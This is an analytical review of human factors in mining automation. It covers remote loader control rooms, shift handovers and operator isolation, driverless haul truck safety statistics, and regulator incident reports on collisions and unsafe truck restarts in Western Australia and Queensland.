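Ten interviews at one mine are enough to show that these problems can occur and to suggest how they arise, but not to show how common they are at other mines. Calculating an average workload for five operators would be pointless. The researchers also visited when the network was performing worse than usual. They did not test anyone's situation awareness, for example with SAGAT questions, or count errors after good and bad handovers. Their conclusion that hurried handovers and missing cues could compromise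 safety is plausible but not demonstrated. The study also can't separate the effects of automation from those of the roster, since operators would probably have felt less cut off if they had worked the same shifts as the crew underground.

### Sound

Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues list the missing loader sounds and the lack of audible alarms among the mine's weaknesses, whereas the Northparkes operators had sound and switched it off. The two findings are compatible. Engine noise is continuous, and most of it means nothing to someone in charge of three loaders, but an alarm sounds only when something happens and reaches an operator who is looking at another screen.

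Safe to Work, a trade magazine, suggests that remote operators can sometimes do administrative work while listening for alerts. At the mine that Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues studied, the alerts made no sound. But giving every fault message a sound would repeat the mistake Northparkes made with its alarms. A few distinct sounds, each for something the operator must act on, seem a sensible compromise, although neither study tested this.

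Raw sound is more useful in some other jobs. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe automated drills whose operators can no longer hear when the drill reaches a cavity or clay. The drills cannot handle all ground conditions, so people still have to take over in the difficult ones. A microphone may be worth having there despite the noise.

### Where to put the control room

Mines have put their control rooms underground, on the surface above, or in distant cities. At one site that Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited, staff liked having theirs underground because it kept operators in touch with everyone else there. But operators in an underground control room have to travel down to it and face some of the dangers that automation was meant to remove. The Grosvenor coal mine in Queensland started with its control room underground and moved it to the surface to get people away from the coal seam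 and heavy machinery, as iTnews' *Anglo American to bring remote operators to surface* reported.

A surface control room saves operators the journey underground, but they lose some contact with the work there. One metal mine moved the control room for its underground trains, crusher and hoist to the surface. The operators were reluctant at first and then came to like the convenience, but they lost their everyday contact with maintenance crews and some understanding of how their decisions affected repairs. New operators also find it hard to learn from the surface what the underground equipment is like. One resulting mistake is to keep filling a train after all 21 wagons are full, which people in the control room call "doing a number 22".

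A control room in a city mainly helps with recruitment. One company runs its loaders from both the mine and its city office. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that the city room lets people keep working for the mine when they can't fly in and out for their shifts.

These are impressions from individual sites, and nobody has compared errors or output between the locations. Contact probably gets harder with distance, but distance isn't the only cause of isolation. The isolated operators whom Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues interviewed worked at the mine, with the foreman in the next office. Their supervisor started each shift in the control room, spent most of it underground and came back before the end, so the operators had at least one regular link with the crew below.

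Control room operators most need to know whether anyone is in the loaders' area. Mines close these areas to people and other vehicles while the loaders are running, which is probably one reason Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries. But they mention cases in which someone started automated equipment in a closed area while people were at another working face inside it.

Closing off an area also gives mines a financial reason to keep people out. In Pettersson and Raschperger's simulation, sending people in to deal with a boulder blocking a drawpoint reduced production by about 3,000 tonnes, compared with 110 tonnes for a remotely controlled rock breaker. The gap is large partly because they assumed that the tunnel would stay closed to loaders for the rest of the shift once people went in. Fewer visits reduce the danger, but they also leave fewer people who have recently seen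 the roadway and can describe it to the operator.

When people do go in, they depend on the control room. Someone collecting a loader at the second mine had to know what its operator had been doing there, and then put up barriers, secure the passages and reattach safety chains.

### Shift change with the loaders running

When drivers sit in the cabs, the loaders stand idle while one crew leaves the mine and the next enters. According to Global Mining Review, shift changes are among the largest causes of lost time underground. Keeping the loaders running through shift changes and blasting raised daily output at Northparkes by 23 per cent.

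Control-room crews need longer handovers than the crews of parked machines because they have more to cover. The incoming operator takes over several loaders that may be anywhere in their cycle, and needs to know the planned sequence of drawpoints, any speed limits, any unreliable sensors and anyone waiting to enter the area. A loader arrives for filling about once a minute, so the outgoing operator must either fill buckets while explaining or let the loaders wait. A five-minute wait would give up a small part of what the mine gains by running through the shift change, and seems well worth it.

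The short, uneven handovers at the second mine show that operators get the extra time only if managers schedule an overlap between shifts. Managers may be tempted not to, because production no longer stops when the handover is poor.

Safe to Work also raises the possibility that surface operators at longwall coal mines could work shifts shorter than the traditional 12 hours underground, and so be less tired. But a control room that went from 12-hour to 8-hour shifts would have three handovers a day instead of two, so the quality of handovers would matter more.

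### Rotating crews between the control room and the mine

In longwall mining, a machine called a shearer cuts back and forth along a wall of coal, under a row of powered supports that hold up the roof. The coal face is dangerous. A methane explosion at the Grosvenor mine seriously burned five miners in May 2020.

At an automated longwall in Australia, two members of the crew now work in a surface control room while most of the others remain underground. Miners rotate through the surface jobs and work their other shifts underground, which shares out the sedentary, mentally demanding work and keeps up their knowledge of the mine. They told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the screens gave them no sound, no vibration and no view of places without a camera, and that it was sometimes hard to communicate with the face. A miner who has recently worked underground can fill in some of the missing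 information and understands what the crew there are dealing with.

Rotation preserves only the skills that people still use underground. Wakeford writes in *Mining's digital evolution* that Anglo American ran all three of its Australian underground coal mines from surface control rooms in 2024. At one of them, Aquila, surface operators controlled more than 98 per cent of the shearer's passes after the first block of coal. A miner on an underground shift there can learn about the roof and the maintenance work but will hardly ever drive the shearer.

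Anglo American has also automated some of the monitoring. According to International Mining, eight cameras along the coal face detect blockages and alert the operator. Still, Wakeford says the automation has trouble with blockages, maintenance and unusual geology, and relies on experienced shearer operators to help train the system and check how it handles unusual cases. These operators learned their trade by driving the machine. Bainbridge described the same dependence on former manual operators in process plants, and rotation doesn't solve the problem if nobody drives by hand any more.

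The Kiirunavaara iron mine in Sweden keeps both manual and semi-autonomous loaders, so people can learn on one and move to the other. Northparkes has only automated loaders and will eventually have to train operators who have never sat in a cab, perhaps by using a simulator. Some of its crews trained everyone to run the loaders remotely, so people can rotate between the control room and other jobs, while other crews preferred specialists.

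Northparkes operators still get manual practice by filling the bucket, but automation can now do that too. Mining Weekly's *Sandvik introduces AutoMine® AutoLoad 2.0 for improved autonomous bucket loading* describes a system in which operators teach the loader how to fill its bucket at each drawpoint and then no longer need to help. Sandvik's field tests showed 8 per cent more tonnes loaded per hour, according to Engineering News' *Improved autonomous bucket loading*. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that finding ways to train people without cab experience may matter less once loaders fill their own buckets. That is probably right for ordinary loads, but if a loader gets stuck against a boulder, the operator who has to take manual control and free it may not have driven one for weeks.

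## Driverless haul trucks and the people who drive among them

At surface mines, driverless haul trucks share the roads with people, whereas mines close off the tunnels where underground loaders run. These people spray the roads to keep the dust down, level them, clear up around the excavators and service the equipment, and most of them drive crewed vehicles. They don't supervise the trucks, but their safety depends on knowing where the trucks are about to go.

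### How the system works

A driverless truck follows a digital map of the mine's roads, loading areas and tipping points, and finds its position by GPS. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that about 90 per cent of Rio Tinto's haul trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia are now driverless, and that staff in Perth monitor them from around 1,500 kilometres away. The map has to match the ground, which changes every time a truck tips a load. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examines one mine as it switched from crewed to driverless trucks. Trucks there sometimes reversed into piles of rock, partly because nobody had surveyed the piles into the map.

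A controller gives a truck a job, such as driving to a particular excavator, and the system reserves a stretch of road ahead for that truck alone. This stretch appears on a screen as a permission line in front of the truck. At an intersection, the line also shows which way the truck will turn.

Reserving the road works very well between driverless trucks. Before the switch to driverless trucks, 13 per cent of the truck incidents that Pascoe and colleagues counted involved one truck failing to give way to another. They counted no such incidents between driverless trucks.

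The system does not control crewed vehicles, so it has to keep the driverless trucks away from them. Each crewed vehicle carries positioning equipment, and the system draws a zone around the vehicle, sometimes called a safety bubble. If the zone crosses a truck's lane, the truck brakes, and in an emergency it applies all its brakes at once. Later versions also predict where a crewed vehicle is heading, so trucks can slow down earlier.

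The trucks also carry laser scanners and radar to detect anything that doesn't transmit its position. At the mine that Pascoe and colleagues studied, these sensors could not distinguish tumbleweed from a road divider, and some trucks slid out of their lanes after braking for a suddenly detected object. The sensors also detected little to the side of the truck. A vehicle without positioning equipment therefore had to travel with an escort that had it. When an escort broke down, only the scanners and radar were left to stop a truck from hitting the escorted vehicle.

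People in crewed vehicles follow the driverless trucks on a site awareness display, an in-cab screen that shows the trucks' positions and planned paths. At an industry forum, Neil Pollard (2023) of the mining company Glencore distinguished three kinds of collision technology. The first informs drivers about what is nearby and where it is heading, the second instructs them to act, and the third makes the machine act. The site awareness display mostly informs, with a soft beep at most. If a driverless truck and a crewed water cart are on course to collide, the truck brakes by itself, but the water cart's driver has to decide to stop.

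### How many trucks there are

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 driverless haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including trucks that are equipped to run without a driver but may not be doing so yet. In May 2022 the total was 1,068, according to Mining Technology, with 706 in Australia and 69 in China. China now has 3,843, about two thirds of the total.

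These counts are rough. One supplier, EACON, says it has delivered more than 3,000 driverless mining trucks, according to the trade publication Skillings. Another, CiDi, has more than 1,700 vehicles, most of them in China. Their combined total is higher than GlobalData's count for all of China, so the companies and GlobalData are probably counting different things.

The shift to China matters for the evidence on safety. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched worldwide for incidents involving automated mining equipment but found detailed descriptions only in Australia, which now has less than a third of the trucks. China has added almost all of its trucks since the period those incidents cover.

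### The safety record

At Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine in Western Australia, the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90 per cent, from 590 to 51 per million hours, over the four years in which driverless trucks replaced crewed ones. Pascoe and colleagues at Curtin University calculated this from the mine's own database. They did not name the mine, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as Jimblebar.

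The figure compares the whole site at the start and end of the period. Pascoe and colleagues also compared the two kinds of truck directly. Crewed trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless ones had 866, about a tenth fewer. A change that cuts incidents by a tenth seems unlikely to have cut the site's rate by nine tenths.

The study also gives an overall average of 921 incidents per million hours, although its highest rate for any single year is 858. An average cannot be higher than every figure that goes into it, so either the yearly rates use a different count of hours or there is an error. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of what driverless trucks achieved.

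The types of incident are more informative. The table uses the counts by Pascoe and colleagues for the financial years 2014 to 2018.

| | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries | 136 | 3 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 33 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 | 0 |
| Truck slid or left its lane | 20 | 190 |

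Drivers suffered 136 injuries in or on crewed trucks, many of them to the back, neck or shoulders from long hours on rough roads and from heavy loading. Most of these injuries stop occurring once nobody is in the cab. The three injuries involving driverless trucks happened to people refuelling, testing or repairing them.

Driverless trucks also came into contact with other machines about 70 per cent less often per hour driven than trucks with drivers. BHP reported a similar result in 2022, when it said that driverless trucks at Jimblebar had 75 per cent fewer collisions than its mines without them.

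Driverless trucks left their lanes far more often than trucks with drivers, for instance on wet roads, which they cannot detect and controllers have to mark for them. But the comparison is biased against driverless trucks, because the system records every time one leaves its lane, while a driver who drifts a metre to one side and back leaves no record.

Pascoe and colleagues nearly missed other incidents. When they first searched the database for health and safety incidents, some that they already knew about were missing, because staff had filed a significant share of the driverless incidents as having a "financial" impact instead. When nobody is in the truck, a collision can seem to be only a matter of repairs, but safety statistics that omit such incidents will make driverless trucks look safer than they are.

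Rio Tinto presented its own comparison at the same forum as Pollard in 2023. Its sites with driverless trucks had about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours, compared with 2.76 at its sites with crewed trucks. About half of its surface mines use driverless trucks, and most of those are in Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that the comparison is therefore partly between Australia and other countries.

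Near-miss counts are also uncertain. Anthony Margetts (2023), in slides for the New South Wales regulator, said that people significantly under-report near misses in every sector of mining. It isn't obvious whether this favours crewed or driverless fleets. A near miss between crewed trucks goes unrecorded if neither driver mentions it. A driverless truck keeps a record, but someone still has to review it and decide that the event was a near miss.

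All these figures come from mining companies or their databases, and the companies had reasons to want a good result. But a tenfold difference leaves room for a lot of error, and the Jimblebar counts of injuries and collisions were also lower with driverless trucks. Driverless trucks are very probably safer overall, but most of the gain comes from removing the truck driver, and people in other vehicles still work around the trucks.

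### Incidents reported in Western Australia

The Western Australian regulator publishes short summaries of mining incidents so that other mines can learn from them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found 53 summaries about driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. The largest group, 18, involved a crewed vehicle that entered a truck's path and made the truck brake. The two vehicles collided in seven of the 18. The crewed vehicles included water carts, dozers, graders, service vehicles and light vehicles (the pickups and four-wheel drives people use to get around a mine).

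Most such encounters evidently end with the truck stopping, and few become a public summary. The summaries cover a whole state for more than 11 years, while Jimblebar alone recorded 135 cases in five financial years in which a truck detected that it might collide with another machine. The proportion of collisions in the summaries, seven out of 18, therefore can't be taken as the rate for all such encounters.

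The summaries also don't include hours worked. Australia's driverless fleet had grown to 561 trucks by 2021, so the number of incidents could have risen while each truck became safer. The summaries are only a few sentences long, so in many of the 18 cases that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues classified as "loss of situation awareness", nobody outside the investigation can tell what the driver knew.

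The Jimblebar database suggests that the drivers who clear spilled rock around the excavators, in dozers and other machines, have more trouble than the summaries imply. Their machines were involved in 66 of the 432 driverless truck incidents, compared with five for light vehicles. The system can move a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other, and dozer drivers who weren't watching their displays were surprised to find a lane running through their work area.

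This is easy to understand because a dozer driver has to watch the blade. Grader drivers had the same problem before automation, and one reversed in front of a crewed truck while watching the blade. Only three incidents with crewed trucks involved clean-up machines, but that count would leave out any case where the truck driver saw a dozer and slowed down, since there would have been no incident to report.

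### The water cart collision of August 2014

One of the seven collisions happened at Jimblebar during the night shift on 16 August 2014. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* gives the regulator's account.

A driverless truck was hauling waste rock. The controller directed it to turn right at an intersection on the pit floor and drive round a loop into position under an excavator's bucket. A water cart was coming the other way. As the truck turned across its path, the driver of the water cart realised where the truck was going and tried to get clear, but the two collided. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

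The intersection and the loop existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground, and nobody had told the drivers what they were for. The driver of the water cart could see no reason for a truck to turn on that stretch of pit floor.

At a mine with crewed trucks, drivers ask each other by radio for permission to pass, although they sometimes forget. Here the water cart's driver had nobody to ask, because the truck was driverless. The controller knew about the turn and could have warned the driver, but would first have had to realise that the water cart was there and that its driver needed to know.

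The other source was the site awareness display in the water cart, which was meant to let the driver monitor the truck's path. WorkSafe WA found that the driver was "not fully aware" of that path. It does not record whether the driver looked at the display or how long the permission line for the turn had been on it. If the line appeared only a few seconds before the truck turned, the driver could have checked the screen shortly before that and still not known about the turn.

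"Loss" of situation awareness is as doubtful a description here as it was at Wilpinjong, because the driver may never have had the information. Information about the turn was split between the control system, the controller and the driver, and the mine had no reliable way of getting it to the driver, the only person who could have kept out of the way.

The truck detected the water cart only once it was in the truck's path, which was too late to stop. At about 40 kilometres per hour, a truck covers 11 metres a second. Mines in Western Australia did not start using the software that predicts where crewed vehicles are heading until after this collision. The software gives the truck more time and works whether or not the other driver is looking at a screen.

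WorkSafe WA listed the unmarked intersection among the direct causes. It listed the driver's incomplete awareness and the mine's poor control over changes to its digital roads as contributory causes. That order seems right, because markings would have alerted every driver to expect turning trucks without demanding more of their attention. A mine can also refuse to release a new road in the control system until someone has marked it on the ground and told the drivers about it.

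NSW Resources' *Weekly incident summary week ending 4 April 2025* (2025) circulated the account to mines in New South Wales more than ten years later, though no new collision had prompted it. The lesson applies wherever a digital map can change faster than the signs.

### Misreading the display, or looking at it too long

In four other summaries, the site awareness display was working and the driver was using it, but the vehicles still collided or came within metres of each other.

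In June 2019 a water cart entered an intersection at night in front of a driverless truck. A light tower was shining at the water cart's windscreen, so the driver could not see the intersection properly and relied on the display to check for trucks. The driver misread the truck's position, then braked and stopped three metres from it. The display shows the mine from above, so a driver has to match its symbols to the lights ahead. A glance outside would normally correct a mismatch, but the glare prevented this.

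In March 2016, the driver of another water cart read the display correctly. The driver had moved onto an active haul road on a ramp while spraying, saw an approaching truck on the screen and judged that there was enough room. The truck braked when it detected the water cart, but its wheels locked and it slid into the cart. This was a failure of projection, the third of Endsley's levels. The driver knew where the truck was but not how it would behave in the next few seconds, which is hard to predict from a map with a line on it. The truck had also detected the water cart late, because the cart was approaching from a side where the truck's view was impaired.

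In January 2015, the driver of a light vehicle had the opposite experience. He saw a truck's lights as he approached an intersection and looked at the screen to find out which way it would turn. The permission line wasn't visible at that scale, so he zoomed out. When he saw the truck's headlights again, they were turning towards him and both vehicles were entering the intersection. They stopped five to ten metres apart. He had used the display as intended, but it took too long. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres per hour travels 22 metres during two seconds of adjusting a screen.

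In December 2014, the driver of a light vehicle was concentrating on its screen at a Y-shaped intersection when the zone around the vehicle crossed an empty truck's lane. The truck made an emergency stop, and the vehicles ended up about four metres apart. The screen was between the front seats, outside the driver's field of view, and the investigators concluded that it had distracted the driver. The intersection also broke the mine's traffic rules, and the mine was already rebuilding it as a T-junction.

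Two of these problems have fairly obvious remedies. The mine can mount the screen near the windscreen, and the software can set the scale automatically so that the permission line of any approaching truck is always visible. Northparkes did something similar for its loaders when it put the distance to the tunnel walls next to the video that operators were already watching.

An alert would help a driver who isn't looking at the screen. It would have to be selective, because a dozer near an excavator has trucks close by for most of the shift, and its driver would soon learn to ignore an alert that sounded for each one. An instruction to stop, which falls in Pollard's second category, might work better if it came only when the driver's vehicle was heading into a truck's reserved road. Neither the regulator nor Burgess-Limerick and colleagues tested such a change.

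The display can also be wrong. At Jimblebar, the symbol for a crewed vehicle sometimes flipped to face the other way, and trucks reacted to a movement that was not happening. A truck that someone has just restarted by hand may take a while to appear on the display.

These cases show that a driver can fail to get information in time from a display in the cab, even when trying hard. They don't show that the displays do more harm than good, because nobody writes a report when a driver checks the screen, sees a truck coming and waits.

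### A light vehicle that drove on

In January 2018 a driverless truck approached an intersection with its permission line showing a right turn. It slowed and began to turn. A light vehicle coming from the opposite direction entered the intersection without giving way, although the mine's rules required it to. The truck braked and stopped, and the light vehicle passed less than ten metres in front of it. The light vehicle's driver did not stop, make an emergency call or report what had happened, and the mine learned of it from the truck's recordings.

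Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone could fail to notice a haul truck at that distance. They think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop and drove in front of it on purpose. That would be over-trust, because a driverless truck can slide when it brakes on a wet road. They point out that over-trust and a slide together could kill someone.

This may be right, but there are other explanations. For example, the driver may not have noticed the truck until the light vehicle was already in the intersection. Driving on would then be reasonable, since stopping would leave the vehicle in front of the truck.

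Habit could also explain it. On public roads in Australia, a vehicle turning right gives way to oncoming traffic. If the light vehicle was going straight ahead, its driver may have followed that rule and forgotten the mine's. The truck had also slowed for the turn, and when a truck with a driver slows at an intersection, other people often assume the driver is letting them through. Anyone who assumed that here was treating the truck as if it had a driver, which is almost the opposite of trusting its automation too much.

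The failure to report is weak evidence either way, because someone who had knowingly taken a risk would keep quiet, and so would someone who had made an embarrassing mistake and feared losing a permit to drive in the pit.

An interview with the driver might have settled the matter. To find out whether over-trust is common, a mine would need to compare how often light vehicles cut in front of driverless and crewed trucks. That is difficult because crewed trucks don't usually record these encounters, and under-reporting them would make it look as if people take more chances around driverless trucks.

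### Regulators' reports since 2024

More recent reports from Western Australia describe similar problems, although they cover mine vehicles in general. The regulator, now called WorkSafe Mines Safety, wrote in its *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) that mines were reporting too many incidents involving light vehicles, haulage equipment and other mobile machinery. Its *Reportable incidents* describes patterns that include poor lines of sight, distracted drivers, reduced situation awareness and a disproportionate number of light vehicles in collisions and in accidents where a vehicle leaves the road.

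These are largely the difficulties that drivers had around driverless trucks between 2014 and 2019. Some evidently come from putting small and very large vehicles on the same roads, whether or not the trucks have drivers. The reports don't separate driverless trucks from crewed ones, so they can't show whether better software has reduced the number of crewed vehicles that end up in a truck's path.

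WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Incident Summary June 2025 edition* (2025) describes a near miss between a dump truck and a light vehicle whose driver had obtained approval. The training had not adequately covered how vehicles should pass each other. WorkSafe Mines Safety advised mines to consider virtual safety zones for all vehicles, among other measures. Mines with driverless trucks already have such zones. In December 2014, one such zone stopped a truck four metres from a light vehicle whose driver was looking at the screen.

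## Taking manual control of a stopped driverless truck: the December 2019 near miss

A driverless truck that has stopped for a crewed vehicle's safety zone starts driving again by itself once the zone is gone. On 29 December 2019, at an open-pit mine in Western Australia, two trucks did this as two operators were boarding them. One operator got into the cab, braked and switched the truck to manual mode. The other got out of the way as the truck drove past. Neither was injured.

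The main account is *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS), then the state's mining regulator. The report doesn't name the mine or identify who gave which instruction, but the sequence of events is clear enough to show what people got wrong.

### Which stopped trucks are safe to approach

Trucks can stand still in different modes, and what would set them moving again depends on the mode.

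| Mode | What the truck does | What makes it move | Safe to approach on foot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Drives itself, or waits for its next job | A command from the haulage system | No |
| Exception | Applies all its brakes because of a hazard | The hazard going away | No |
| Suspended | Stands still | Someone returning it to service | Yes |
| Manual | Obeys a driver in the cab | The driver | Only once the driver has parked it securely |

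DMIRS says a truck in exception mode is unsafe to approach, and contrasts this with suspended mode. It doesn't define "suspended", but the contrast makes sense only if a suspended truck stays stationary until someone deliberately returns it to work.

Lights on the truck show its mode, and two blasts of the horn warn that it is about to drive forward. The lights matter because a truck in exception mode and a suspended truck otherwise look much the same to someone standing next to them. DMIRS does not give the lights' colours.

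Accidents can also happen in manual mode. In February 2018, a worker calibrating a driverless truck drove it a short distance and parked it, and it then rolled forward into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that a loss of manual driving skill may have contributed.

Western Australia already had a code of practice for such machines, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). It defines a safe state as one in which a hazardous event is unlikely "if autonomous activity continues". A truck in exception mode meets this definition for traffic, because it waits for the road to clear, but not for a person on its ladder, because their presence has no effect on when it moves.

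### How the trucks came to move

A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the haulage system failed. Driverless trucks stop when they lose communications, so when two of them stopped, people assumed that lost communications were the reason and sent two operators to drive them away.

The trucks still had communications, but other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the safety zones around those vehicles were holding the trucks in exception mode. DMIRS doesn't explain how a vehicle that has dropped off the network can still have a safety zone. Presumably the system keeps a zone around the last known position because the vehicle may well still be there.

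People at the mine also believed that none of the driverless trucks could resume work, and someone gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. Deactivating a vehicle removed its zone. While the operators were moving to board, someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost communications, which removed the last zone keeping the trucks stopped. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns and drove forward.

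The horn warned the operator, but it is unclear how much time it gave. In DMIRS's account, the operator who took control entered the cab after hearing it. The regulator's earlier summary, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce, describes the truck moving as the driver entered the cab. The timing matters because someone halfway up the ladder when the horn sounds has fewer options than someone on the ground.

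### What people believed

The first mistake was to think the trucks had stopped because they had lost communications. This was a reasonable guess, because a communications trailer had failed. The mine had also had communications problems before, which DMIRS thinks may have made the operators less alert to the danger. The trucks' connection status would have shown that the guess was wrong. The trucks were later found to have been connected throughout, so the control system probably had this information at the time, but DMIRS doesn't say whether it was on anyone's screen.

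The operators believed that the trucks could not restart partly because of this guess, but relying on that belief would have been unsafe even if the guess had been right. A truck that has lost its connection may regain it at any moment and restart. To board safely, the operators needed to know that the trucks were suspended, which they could not work out from the reason for the stop.

The vehicles' zones were the only thing keeping the trucks still, but whoever ordered the vehicles deactivated seems to have regarded this as cleanup after the outage. That person needed to know which trucks each zone was holding and whether anyone was standing near them. Software could list the trucks that a deactivation would release and require confirmation, but checking whether anyone was nearby would have taken a radio call to the operators.

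The operators saw two stationary trucks and treated them as safe to board. This was a mode error, since the operators acted as if the trucks were suspended, but the trucks were in exception mode. DMIRS found that the operators had not observed the mode lights, perhaps because they thought they already knew why the trucks had stopped.

However, looking at the lights might not have been enough, because DMIRS also found that people did not clearly understand what the trucks would do in each mode. An operator who read "exception" correctly but took it to mean that the truck had shut down would still have climbed aboard.

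### The regulator's findings

DMIRS named three direct causes. The operators tried to board trucks that were not under their control, they did not identify that the trucks were in exception mode, and deactivating the light vehicles let the trucks return to autonomous mode. It listed seven contributory causes:

- the trucks were in exception mode and not suspended
- people lacked a clear understanding of the modes
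- the communications network had little redundancy
- staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls
- the operators did not observe the mode lights
- earlier communications problems may have desensitised them
- the trucks did not detect a person about to board.

Two of the three direct causes are things the operators did or failed to do. That is accurate but puts too much emphasis on the operators. They had gone where someone sent them, and the trucks moved because of a decision made elsewhere. DMIRS describes no apparent way they could have known about that decision. The ability to override a safety control seems at least as important as the operators' failure to observe the lights, because it allowed one person to release a truck onto another person.

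Burgess-Limerick and colleagues use the case as an example of an accident that can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. This isn't quite true of the whole sequence, because the trailer did fail, but its failure only stopped the trucks, which harmed nobody. The danger came from the restart, during which nothing broke. The trucks waited for the zones to clear, sounded their horns and then resumed. A more reliable network would have prevented this near miss, but the same thing could happen whenever a fault in one vehicle's radio holds up a truck and someone removes that vehicle from the system.

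DMIRS told mines to review their boarding procedures. Among other things, they should base the procedures on the manufacturer's recommendations, observe people doing the task, assess the risks of letting anyone override a safety control, and make sure that people in the field can recognise which trucks are safe to approach. An existing code already defined "mode indicator" and "safe state", and in 2015 it had listed "accessing or checking autonomous equipment that has failed" among the risks to consider, but the code had evidently not been enough by itself to ensure that people could recognise a safe truck.

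### A restarted truck that others could not see

On 3 October 2018 a driverless truck stopped on a ramp, and the mine set up a single lane for other driverless trucks to pass it. A worker came to recover the stopped truck, started it and drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck, and the two collided.

The driver knew they had control of the truck. But a truck restarted by hand does not broadcast its position straight away, so the haulage system did not yet have the position it needed to keep the other truck clear. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the driver had no indication of this delay and could not see the other truck coming up from behind.

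Haight and Burgess-Limerick say that all the components functioned as intended here too. That description is too favourable, because the design lets a truck drive into traffic before it has transmitted its position. A designer could prevent the truck from moving until its position is being received, or at least add a light in the cab that shows when it is. Until the design is changed, the controller can keep other trucks off the ramp during a recovery, which would lose a few minutes' production.

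### A driver who had control without knowing it

On 19 June 2014 a check driver was riding in a driverless truck to calibrate it. The driver apparently switched it to manual mode by accident. Fifteen seconds later the truck ran up onto a windrow, but nobody was hurt.

The driver pressed the wrong switch, which was a slip, and then made a mode error by letting the truck carry on as if it were still steering itself. This is the reverse of the December 2019 case, in which the operators thought the automation had released control of the trucks when it hadn't. Even at 20 kilometres per hour, a truck covers more than 80 metres in fifteen seconds, so a clear signal that the mode had changed would probably have given the driver time to steer or brake.

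A sound may be better than a light for this, because the driver could have been looking at the calibration equipment. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest something similar for a remotely operated drill rig. Its operator uses a wireless Xbox controller whose buttons and sticks do different things in drilling, setup and driving modes. A sound could identify the current mode without the operator having to look.

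Mode confusion also happens with equipment other than driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched about 92,000 US mining injury and near-miss records from 2010 to 2020 and found 76 that seemed to involve automation, though none involved automated mining equipment. Most, they say, involved someone switching equipment such as conveyors and automatic doors between manual and automatic by accident, or switching it deliberately without knowing which mode was on. Some people suffered broken arms or legs. The category is loose, however. They quote the example of a welder whose eyes were burned because he didn't know a colleague had adjusted his automatic welding shield.

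### Christmas Creek and Goonyella

On 11 February 2019 a driverless truck reversed into a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia. According to a press account that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, the truck stopped when it lost communications. When the Wi-Fi returned, its laser scanner detected the parked truck behind it, and it stayed where it was before reversing.

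While Fortescue was still investigating the collision, its chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said it "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*, Reuters). Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reply that some kind of failure appears to have occurred, involving the Wi-Fi link between the truck and the control room.

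Both statements could be true if Gaines meant that no part of the truck or its software had malfunctioned. But that doesn't explain why a truck that had detected an obstacle drove into it. Someone in the control room may have cleared the warning and sent the truck on without knowing what had triggered it. The 2015 code lists restarting a vehicle remotely "without appropriate situational awareness" as a risk. According to Fully Loaded, a trade publication, DMIRS said in March 2019 that it was still in contact with Fortescue about the collision. It added that people in control rooms must make sound decisions and that it was "critical that local conditions are verified". This fits a human decision, but DMIRS was speaking about such systems in general, so it's only a hint.

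Fortescue also said nobody had been at risk. Nobody was in either truck, but someone might have been hurt if an occupied light vehicle had been parked behind.

A collision at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland in August 2023 came closer to that. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, describes how communications failed while a driverless truck was in position at an excavator. The excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was going back, communications returned and the truck began reversing. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck hit it.

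The Queensland regulator found no defect in the equipment and advised mines to review how they start up after communications outages. At Goonyella, the truck's circuit had actually lost communications, as people wrongly believed had happened in December 2019, but knowing this did not protect anyone. An outage leads people to leave their cabs, and the trucks can start moving when communications return, while those people are still outside.

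### Conditions for a safe handover

Before anyone walks up to a truck, the controller should suspend it, and the person approaching should check from a distance that its lights show it is in suspended mode. Each step can catch a mistake in the other, such as the controller suspending the wrong truck.

It must also be clear who has the authority to move the truck. In December 2019 the operators thought they were taking over while the haulage system still had control, and whoever deactivated the last vehicle unintentionally set the trucks moving. The controller and the operator should therefore confirm by name which truck is being handed over and who has control of it. The 2015 code similarly recommends procedures for "checking, clearing and acknowledging" a change of mode. The October 2018 collision suggests that the truck must also be visible to the rest of the system before its new driver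 moves it.

Finally, the truck should not restart just because the reason for stopping has gone away. Someone should have to release it after checking that everybody is clear. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, treats removing an immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for a task and resuming the task as separate stages. Before a robot resumes, the survey recommends interrupting stale actions and verifying that the robot can continue. Neither step happened with the two trucks, which carried out a command from before the stop.

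To hand a truck back, the driver parks it, leaves the cab, walks clear and tells the controller, who returns it to autonomous mode only after checking that its next command still makes sense. If a truck starts without the "all clear" in place, the 2015 code classes this as an uncommanded movement, which the mine must report.

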